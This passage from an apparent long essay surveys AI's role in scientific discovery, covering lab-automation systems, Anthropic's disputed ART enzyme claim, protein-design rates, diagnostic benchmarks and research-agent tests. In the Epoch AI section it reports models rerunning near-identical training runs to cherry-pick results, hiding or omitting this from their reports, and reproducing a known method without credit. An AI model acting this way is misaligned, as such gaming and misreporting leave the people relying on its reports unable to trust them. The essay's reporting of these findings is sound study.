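Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem and got a proof by a method no human had thought of. Like the results above, this far less famous one doesn't fit the claim that AI can only repeat its training text.

The autumn's results also partly address the narrower doubt that AI might be good only at finding counterexamples. Two of them did require finding a single object, a flow that blows up in one case and an algorithm that is slightly too fast in the other. Such problems suit a search, since one success is enough. But the Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many cases, so searching through examples could never have proved it.

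It is still unclear whether AI can choose good questions. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. If so, Wolf's objection to move 37 also applies to the proof, because Riemann had asked the question 167 years earlier. The 3SUM algorithm is the best evidence that AI can choose good questions, but it came from one session in which a system strayed slightly from its task. None of these systems has yet started a field of research that mathematicians then took up.

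A proof shows only what follows from its assumptions, whereas laboratory science also has to find out whether its assumptions are true. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the blow-up doesn't mean that water in a pipe could reach infinite speed. The nine-loop amplitude belongs to a theory that does not describe the real world. Both results are correct, and no experiment could have contradicted them.

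Experiments can also give the wrong answer, which makes it much riskier to try many routes and keep what passes. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 hypotheses in biology and ten of them are true. An experiment supports a true hypothesis 80 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. The laboratory tests them all, keeps those that pass and tests them again. On average, this is what remains:

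| Rounds of testing | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 |
| One | 8 | About 500 |
| Two | 6.4 | About 25 |
| Three | 5.1 | About 1 |

After one round of testing, more than 98 per cent of the apparent discoveries are false. Two more rounds remove nearly all of the false ones, but by then the laboratory has also discarded about half of the true ones. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that errors in each round are independent. A contaminated sample or a faulty instrument could produce the same wrong result every time. Given 10,000 attempted proofs, the proof checker Lean would keep the valid ones and reject the rest in a single round.

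Speed widens the difference between mathematics and laboratory science. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, while each of Yamanaka's tests took more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that laboratory tests of proteins Claude has designed still take weeks. More agents can propose more designs in that time, but they cannot make the cells grow faster.

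Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". In the natural sciences, that would include questions that a reliable simulation or a simple measurement can answer, such as whether a protein binds to its target. It would not yet include the cause of a disease that takes 20 years to develop, because testing even a correct hypothesis might take decades.

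## AI results that needed laboratory experiments

Kitano wanted machines to make discoveries about living things, and those need experiments to support them. Five projects have come closest so far, and people did a different share of the work in each:

| System | What people chose | What the machine supplied | Who did the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | Yeast enzymes whose genes nobody knew | Which genes to test, and how | The machine |
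| Eve, 2015 | Parasite proteins and a library of compounds | Which compounds to test next | The machine |
| Co-Scientist, 2025 | A puzzle about how DNA spreads between bacteria | A ranked list of explanations | People, in advance |
| Robin, 2025 | An eye disease | A treatment strategy, drugs to try and an analysis of the data | People |
| Claude agents, 2026 | A family of enzymes and a database | An unusual pattern of DNA beside one enzyme | People |

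The two older machines ran their own experiments but could consider only a narrow range of hypotheses. The newer systems can propose almost any hypothesis a biologist could state, but people have to run the experiments.

### Adam and Eve

King's team built Adam at Aberystwyth University in Wales. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes coded for the enzymes responsible. Adam had a logical model of yeast's chemistry and a database of genes from other species. For each of these enzymes, it looked for yeast genes similar to those that code for the enzyme in other species, and hypothesized that each match coded for the enzyme in yeast.

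Adam then designed a test. If a certain gene makes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should grow differently when given chemicals involved in the reaction. The robot took the right strains from a freezer, grew them with and without the chemicals, and compared their growth. It could start more than 1,000 such experiments a day.

*The Automation of Science* reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, using 6.6 million measurements of growth. The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. People checked some of the conclusions by hand and confirmed that three genes code for the same enzyme, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. This redundancy may be why biologists had missed the genes. If one gene can stand in for another, removing just one has only a small effect on growth, which takes many precise measurements to detect.

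The team also found good evidence in the literature for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated these as open questions because its database was incomplete. The lysine result was still new and true, and Adam had supplied both the hypothesis and the experiment, but it was minor, concerning one step in the chemistry of a very well-studied organism.

Eve looks for drugs against tropical diseases and can screen more than 10,000 compounds a day. It tests part of a library, retests the promising compounds, and builds a statistical model of how a compound's structure affects its activity. Eve then uses the model to choose which compounds to test next. King's team calculated that this would usually be cheaper than testing the whole library.

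The tests use yeast cells that depend on a protein from either a parasite or a human. A useful compound stops the yeast with the parasite protein from growing but doesn't affect the yeast with the human one. In 2015 the team reported that TNP-470, an experimental cancer drug, blocks an enzyme in one of the parasites that cause malaria. In 2018 they reported the same for triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes. Researchers already knew that triclosan could kill malaria parasites, but they had thought it acted on a different enzyme. Neither compound has become a malaria drug.

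### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Google announced Co-Scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and agents based on Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses. Other agents criticise the hypotheses, compare them in pairs, and use the results to update each one's rating, as in chess. The system then revises the best hypotheses and repeats the process.

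Its most famous test came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London. They study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to get into a new cell, and the tail determines which species it can enter. The DNA does not code for a tail, so it has to take one from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Identical pieces of this DNA had turned up in very different species, and the team spent years working out why. It had found that the shells can use tails from many kinds of phage, but had not yet published this.

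The researchers gave Co-Scientist a short description of the puzzle and some background papers. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top one was the researchers' own explanation. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

New Scientist then pointed out that the background papers included the team's own 2023 paper, whose title said that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. The researchers thought at the time that the shells could take tails only from phages in the same cell, but they later learned that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside it. Co-Scientist may have got the answer by ignoring the assumption that had misled the experts. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

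That makes the achievement smaller than the first headlines suggested, but the team had read those pieces and still needed years to put them together. The test also shared a strength of the CASP contest, because the answer existed but had not been published. However, the result can't count towards reading 1, because the team had already made the discovery. Co-Scientist would have had to supply the idea before they did the experiments.

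In Google's other tests, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and several of them then slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. It also suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, and drugs that act on those targets then reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that these drugs were already well known to work against fibrosis. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish, but most of them never help a patient.

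### Robin

FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced Robin in May 2025. Nature published the papers on Robin and Co-Scientist one after the other in 2026. Robin did more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist because it also analysed the experimental results and used them to decide what to do next.

People asked the AI system Robin to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, which they do less well as the disease advances. It then suggested drugs that might do this. FutureHouse's scientists tested ten of them on cells in the laboratory, and one, Y-27632, worked well.

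Robin next proposed measuring how the drug changed gene activity in the cells. One gene that became more active encodes a pump that removes fats from cells, which suggested how the drug might work. In a second round, Robin proposed related drugs, and one of these, ripasudil, did better than the first drug. The whole project took about two and a half months.

Ripasudil was already a treatment for glaucoma in Japan, and biologists already used Y-27632 to help this kind of eye cell grow. Robin added the proposal to use ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, and some evidence in favour of it. This took Robin to level 3 on King's scale, except that people did the laboratory work. The result would satisfy reading 1 if ripasudil saved the sight of millions of people, but experiments on cells in a dish can't establish whether it will.

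### The enzyme system that Claude found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic introduced a biology laboratory it had been running since the spring and announced the laboratory's first result. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them as a defence against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools.

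Biologists normally search such databases with a program that looks for features they have chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, point out that these programs miss any oddity that is not among those features. An expert reading the DNA might notice it, but no expert can read billions of sequences, a limit close to Kitano's information horizon. The team wanted to know whether a language model could read DNA as an expert does, but on a much larger scale.

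One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed its work, and agents could open new tasks. The search lasted 21.5 hours and took 949 sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and wrote a report. The enzyme comes from "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic calls this arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

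The layout resembles CRISPR, in which a row of repeats stores RNA guides. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory experiments that the ART repeats also produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In earlier data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up to 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A phage is unlikely to make so much of something useless. But Constantin reports that the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

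### How much of the work was Claude's

Anthropic's post says that its scientists' part "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". The technical report describes a larger role. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that compares the documents, the search ran without human help, but in the second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". He added that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment but does not do so yet.

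The session records are unusually good evidence about the first phase, because they show that an agent noticed the repeats without being told to look for them. They are less helpful about what came next. ART was among the top candidates, but people reviewed 19 reports, and their judgement may have mattered a good deal in deciding which deserved months of laboratory work.

Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considers the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone. That seems right about the search, which was at least level 3 on King's scale. The side path partly resembled level 4, since the agent formed a smaller question of its own, but people had chosen the subject, and 21 hours is short for a research programme.

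### Whether the enzyme system was new

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team first found them in jumbo phages in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". It had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the newspaper, "Many of us know about these systems."

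Mestre's more serious worry was that Anthropic might have used his team's conversations with Claude to train later versions. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the New York Times story, reports that the team had been sharing its research with the model. In *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, he says the main issue is whether the AI reached the result by its own reasoning or was partly guided by his team's work.

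Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Its original post had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system similar in some ways. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that these replies did not satisfy Mestre, who has stopped using Claude. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the dispute for Scripps News in October.

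The result can plausibly be explained without a leak. Yoon and colleagues found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which would let it detect such a pattern in any sequence. Two groups that examine the same phages can easily find the same thing. Still, only Anthropic can check its training data, so outsiders have to take its word. An independent audit could help, and so could a test on DNA collected after the model's training ended.

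If Anthropic's account is right, ART was new to the published literature, but some people in the field already knew about it. Claude's contribution still has value, just as Darwin's work on natural selection does despite Wallace's. But Mestre's team would presumably have published before long, which weakens the claim that the discovery would probably not have happened without Claude.

Another objection would apply even if nobody had seen the repeats before. Newsroom America describes a viral post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

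The history of CRISPR supports this objection. Japanese researchers reported the repeats in 1987. Experiments showed 20 years later that the repeats belong to a bacterial immune system, and Doudna and Charpentier turned that system into a programmable tool in 2012. The researchers who first saw the repeats did not share the pair's 2020 Nobel Prize, although the prize-winning work depended on theirs.

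ART is now roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, when its function was still unknown. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems have the same combination of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". But most odd patterns in DNA do not lead to a revolution in medicine, and when Anthropic revised its post in late October, it still described ART's function as unknown. ART therefore fails reading 1 for now, because nobody can show that it matters.

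### Protein design by general models

Laboratory tests can measure how often general models succeed at designing proteins such as binders. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many modern medicines do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in August in which Claude designed binders for 15 targets. People chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens. Claude then decided which part of each target to aim for, ran specialised design programs, improved the results over several rounds and chose which designs to send for testing. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

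Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs bound. Adaptyv Bio had run a public competition for one target, RBX1, in which 3.7 per cent of the entries bound. In Claude's best run, 40 per cent of the designs bound, and the one it ranked first bound more tightly than the competition's winner.

In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could also design proteins, using reasoning and code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, though specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a Nature article. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results aren't directly comparable, because the companies gave their models different targets and different help.

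If each design has a probability p of binding, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The last column gives the number of designs needed to make that chance at least 95 per cent:

| Method | Designs that bound | Designs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical project | 10–15% | 19–29 |
| GPT-6.2 | About 11% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets together | 22.6% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets together | 26.7% | 10 |
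| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% | 7 |

Reducing the number of tests from about 25 to seven would be useful. But the formula assumes that every design has the same independent chance of success, and some targets are much harder than others. None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was confirmed as a binder. If each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of all 90 failing would be about 1 in 13,000. The protein has a smooth surface that attracts water, so a binder has little to hold on to. Opus 4.8 succeeded with TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

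Designing binders, like AlphaFold's task, suits a machine because people have defined the task clearly and can measure success. Each binder is new and did what its designer predicted. However, a binder to a well-known target adds little to scientific understanding, and Anthropic notes that making one is only the first step towards a drug.

### Waiting for results

Suppose each round of a protein project takes two days of design, as in Claude's longest sessions, and four weeks of laboratory testing, and the results of each round guide the next. A team would finish about 12 rounds in a year. If the AI's design work took no time, the team would finish 13. If design still took two days but testing took two weeks instead of four, the team would finish almost 23.

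An experiment can also end without a clear answer. Anthropic's test originally had a sixteenth target, but the company left it out because the protein clumped together and stuck to other things, which made the data impossible to interpret. One of the designs for maltose-binding protein repeatedly gave a weak signal, but it was not strong enough to count. The RNA from the ART repeats shows that the phage uses the repeats, but not what it uses them for.

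Medicines take much longer to test. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company used its software to select the target, a protein called TNIK that researchers had studied mainly in cancer, and then to generate molecules to block it.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Insilico begins the search for a target |
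| Early 2021 | It chooses a drug candidate, after making fewer than 80 molecules |
| 2022 | The main safety trial in healthy volunteers begins |
| 2023 | A trial in 71 patients begins |
| June 2025 | Nature Medicine publishes the results of that trial |
| September 2026 | The first patient receives a dose in the Phase 3 trial |
| Late 2029 to late 2030 | Approval, if all goes well |

Insilico went from target to candidate in about 18 months, which is fast for the industry, but the whole path to approval will take ten or eleven years. Even if AI had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, that would shorten the path by only about a seventh.

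The 71-patient trial shows why one experiment was not enough. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That was encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and the margin of error for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. The trial mainly tested safety, and it was too small and too short to show whether the drug keeps people alive or breathing well for years. Phase 3 trials are designed to answer such questions, and they often cost tens of millions of dollars.

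If rentosertib succeeds, it will be one of the better candidates for reading 1 in medicine, because AI had a large part in choosing both the target and the molecule. Nobody will know before about 2030, and many drugs that look good in small trials fail in large ones.

### Making the loop shorter

Some of the time between experiments is spent waiting for samples to be analysed. In a second test, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to find out what a sample contains and how pure it is. Claude finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. The instruments take only minutes, but the laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, largely because samples wait their turn. Claude also suggested the follow-up test that the laboratory had run three days after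 the first measurement. When it read the results of that test, it first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had.

Robots can remove more of the delay by running many experiments at once. Suppose a discovery depends on ten steps, each with 20 possible answers, and testing one answer takes three weeks. A scientist who tests the answers one at a time will need an average of ten or eleven tests per step, or about six years in all. A laboratory that can test all 20 at once will finish in 30 weeks. More robots won't shorten that, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

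King's next machine, Genesis, is meant to work on this scale. It is at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and has 1,000 tiny computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast. Like Adam, it would do its own experiments, but on a much larger subject. Its designers want it to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, in parallel, to improve a model of the yeast cell with thousands of interacting parts. They hope to show that a robot can investigate an area of science faster and more cheaply than people can.

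Adaptyv Bio describes a way to combine such laboratories with the newer AI systems. A general model would interpret the goal and plan the project, specialised models would design the molecules, and an automated laboratory would make and measure them. The general model would then learn from the results. Google researchers are testing a similar loop in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026). Aptamers, which are short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target, are a convenient test case because a machine can build any short sequence to order.

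As in the search for interacting genes, choosing experiments better may help even more than running them faster. In *Arc Discoveries*, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the Arc Institute in California, describes Germinal, an antibody-design method that succeeds up to 22 per cent of the time. He says a laboratory might need to screen only a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. An academic group with one technician could do that without robots.

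The same reasoning applies to clinical trials, where roughly nine in ten drugs fail. If AI could raise the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, each new medicine would require half as many attempts, even if trials were no faster. That would help patients far more than shortening the search for a candidate from 18 months to one month. Confirming the higher rate would be slow, because a company would first have to take dozens of AI-designed drugs through trials.

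## Tests of AI on research tasks and whole projects

Announced discoveries don't show how often an AI system succeeds. A company whose AI solves four of 200 open problems can announce four real discoveries without mentioning the other 196 problems. To measure a system's success rate, researchers have to choose the tasks before it starts and count every result. They have tested AI this way on work ranging from medical diagnosis to whole research projects, and it has done far better at diagnosis.

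### Diagnosing patients step by step

A doctor with a puzzling patient works a little like a scientist, proposing an explanation, ordering a test that might rule it out, and reconsidering when the result comes back. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test of this skill in Science, along with MAI-DxO, a system they had built to take it. In the test, as Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe it in *SDBench*, the AI starts with a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

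A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and answers each request. If the real doctors never ordered a particular test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because a missing one would reveal to the AI that its choice differed from theirs. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 or 5 as correct.

MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese technology report, one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests per turn. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the work.

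The same report describes a patient who had been falling over for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and habit of rarely eating fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that MAI-DxO also raised the accuracy of models from other companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

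EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone, and in a hospital many would have sent such patients to a specialist. The journal's cases are also unusually hard, and because they are published, some could have been in a model's training data. That is less likely for the emergency cases, which come from hospital records that researchers need permission to use, and MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on those. But the lead may depend a good deal on the set-up. In another study of emergency diagnosis, reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model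 scored 67 per cent and physicians 55.

Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's job. Someone has already examined the patient and written an accurate summary, every case has a definite answer, and nobody gets better or worse because of the diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date.

MAI-DxO is good evidence that AI can choose informative tests and revise its conclusions. But it chooses among known diseases, so it doesn't show that AI can discover an unknown cause of disease, as the people who first traced scurvy to a missing nutrient did.

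### From single steps to whole projects

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the broadest set of tests of AI on research itself. It tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems, such as finding papers, analysing data and rerunning published experiments. The hardest tasks required an agent to carry out a complete computing project, from planning the experiment to writing the report. The team gave the agents standard search tools and hid papers published after a fixed date, so that an agent could not score higher just by having better access to the literature.

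The best agents completed about 70 per cent of the individual steps in these projects but only about 1 per cent of whole projects. These figures are compatible because the chance of completing a project falls with each additional step. If each step independently has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing a ten-step project is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. With 13 steps, it is about 1 per cent.

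| Success rate per step | All of 10 steps | All of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

A fairly small improvement in the success rate per step can therefore turn almost certain failure into frequent success. In real projects the steps are not independent. A bad choice of data at the start spoils everything after it, but an agent can also go back and fix a mistake. Suppose it still succeeds at 70 per cent of steps on the first try, notices nine out of ten of its failures, and retries each of those once with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 89 per cent, and it finishes 31 per cent of ten-step projects instead of 3 per cent. Noticing and retrying its failures helps this agent as much as raising its first-try success rate from 70 to 89 per cent would.

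Scores on tests of single research steps have risen quickly. CORE-Bench, a version of which is part of AstaBench, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. According to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of such tests, the best score on CORE-Bench rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 per cent to 64.4 per cent by February 2026. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his newsletter *Import AI 455* that AI can now automate programming, a major component of AI research.

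Research projects include decisions that nobody can grade until much later, if at all, while these tests cover only steps with gradable results. If a project consisted only of such steps, AI should now be able to complete it.

### Papers sent to peer review

One way to judge a whole project is to send the finished paper to reviewers. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three manuscripts written by its research agent, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at a major conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of them passed the first round of review. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. The team withdrew the successful manuscript, as it had agreed to do beforehand.

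One acceptance from three manuscripts is weak evidence of their quality either way. If each had the workshop's average chance of acceptance, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one getting in. There would also be a 22 per cent chance of no more than one getting in, so the result does not show that the papers were below average.

Peer review is unreliable even for human work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Papers are also cheap to generate, so a developer could submit dozens and report only the acceptances. In 2025, a system called Zochi, from the company Intology,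 got a paper into the main proceedings of a language-research conference, which is a higher standard than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a team of six AI agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. The agents tended to fall back on whatever was common in their training data and to drift from the plan when the coding became difficult, which readers could not have learned from the accepted paper alone.

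### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted expert judges and questions whose answers no agent could look up, so they found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. They gave each group's question to an agent, then asked members of that group to grade what it produced. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike the examples it was given.

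Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for computing, and access to the whole web. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a clearer rewrite, but did not help with the research.

The persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1 on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model that failed, and then concluded that no such signal could work.

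The agents' first ideas were close to those of the human authors, and their literature reviews impressed both graders. But the agents tested their ideas on tiny or artificial data sets and dropped them when the results were poor. Because they began with the most ambitious idea each time, they were left with the weakest. The persona agent settled on a method after five hours, though it had set aside 42 for exploration.

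The agents also made poor use of good criticism. A copy of the model reviewed their drafts and never accepted one in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run a different experiment. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

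Neither paper was good, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it. A better test of the reviewer would include some strong papers among the weak ones. If AI is better at judging research, developers could use the AI reviewer to train the AI researcher.

Before the experiment, the team asked 12 of its members to estimate the chance of a "weak accept" or better, and the median answer was 30 per cent. Most of those who answered a question about technical errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on them. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and dealt with almost every fault in their equipment. They also made a few minor findings that interested the experts. For example, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the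 agents found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and people who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach. These biases might explain a score of 3 instead of 4, but they could hardly explain these results. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

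The team repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and saw nearly all the same failures. R&D World reports that this agent spent its $3,000 budget too quickly, running out in just over two days with about 100 hours left. The Opus agents had underspent, leaving more than half of their money unused.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave its agents a score to try to raise, which the projects on personas and tables had lacked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The test compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO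 paper, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. When they could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best. Suppose a new technique is no better than the old one on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will still look about 1.5 points better by luck. The models' records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing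 in its report, and Sol did not mention its own reruns.

Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and a search of the records found no sign of hidden or misreported experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's agents had a number to increase and the others did not. In either case, scientists who receive ten AI reports and cannot tell which one is sound must check all ten, which could take longer than doing the work themselves.

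### Rediscovering what people found

In Epoch AI's test, a system must find something that people have already found, without being told the answer. Such tests are attractive because the examiners already know the correct answer. Their main weakness is contamination, which occurs when the system's training data included the answer or a strong hint of it.

Within months, by the time Epoch AI's results were ready, newer models had come out that had probably read the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Someone who knew only the score would have mistaken this for invention. Still, no model matched the original paper, even when it remembered the method or had access to the text, so the models were also weak at putting a known idea into practice.

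Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, proposes a stricter approach, in which the AI may not learn from human knowledge at all. It gets mathematical software and a source of data, and has to make seven discoveries:

| Subject | What the AI gets | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | The position of any visible object in the sky at any time | Kepler's three laws, and that the planets orbit the Sun |
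| Motion | Control of objects in the video game Minecraft | The law of inertia and the effect of gravity |
| Vibrating strings | The position of every point on simulated strings | The equation for their motion |
| Electromagnetism | A simulator of charges and fields | Maxwell's equations |
| Numerical methods | Software that calculates integrals | A way to solve differential equations as accurate as a standard method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta |
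| Data compression | A large amount of text | Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes |
| Sorting | Many examples of lists in order | A method that needs about n log n steps for n numbers |

For the strings, the answer is

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

where u is how far a point x on the string has moved from rest at time t, and c is the speed of a wave along it. In words, each point accelerates in proportion to how sharply the string curves there. The AI may not know any calculus, so it would have to invent the idea of a derivative before it could write this down.

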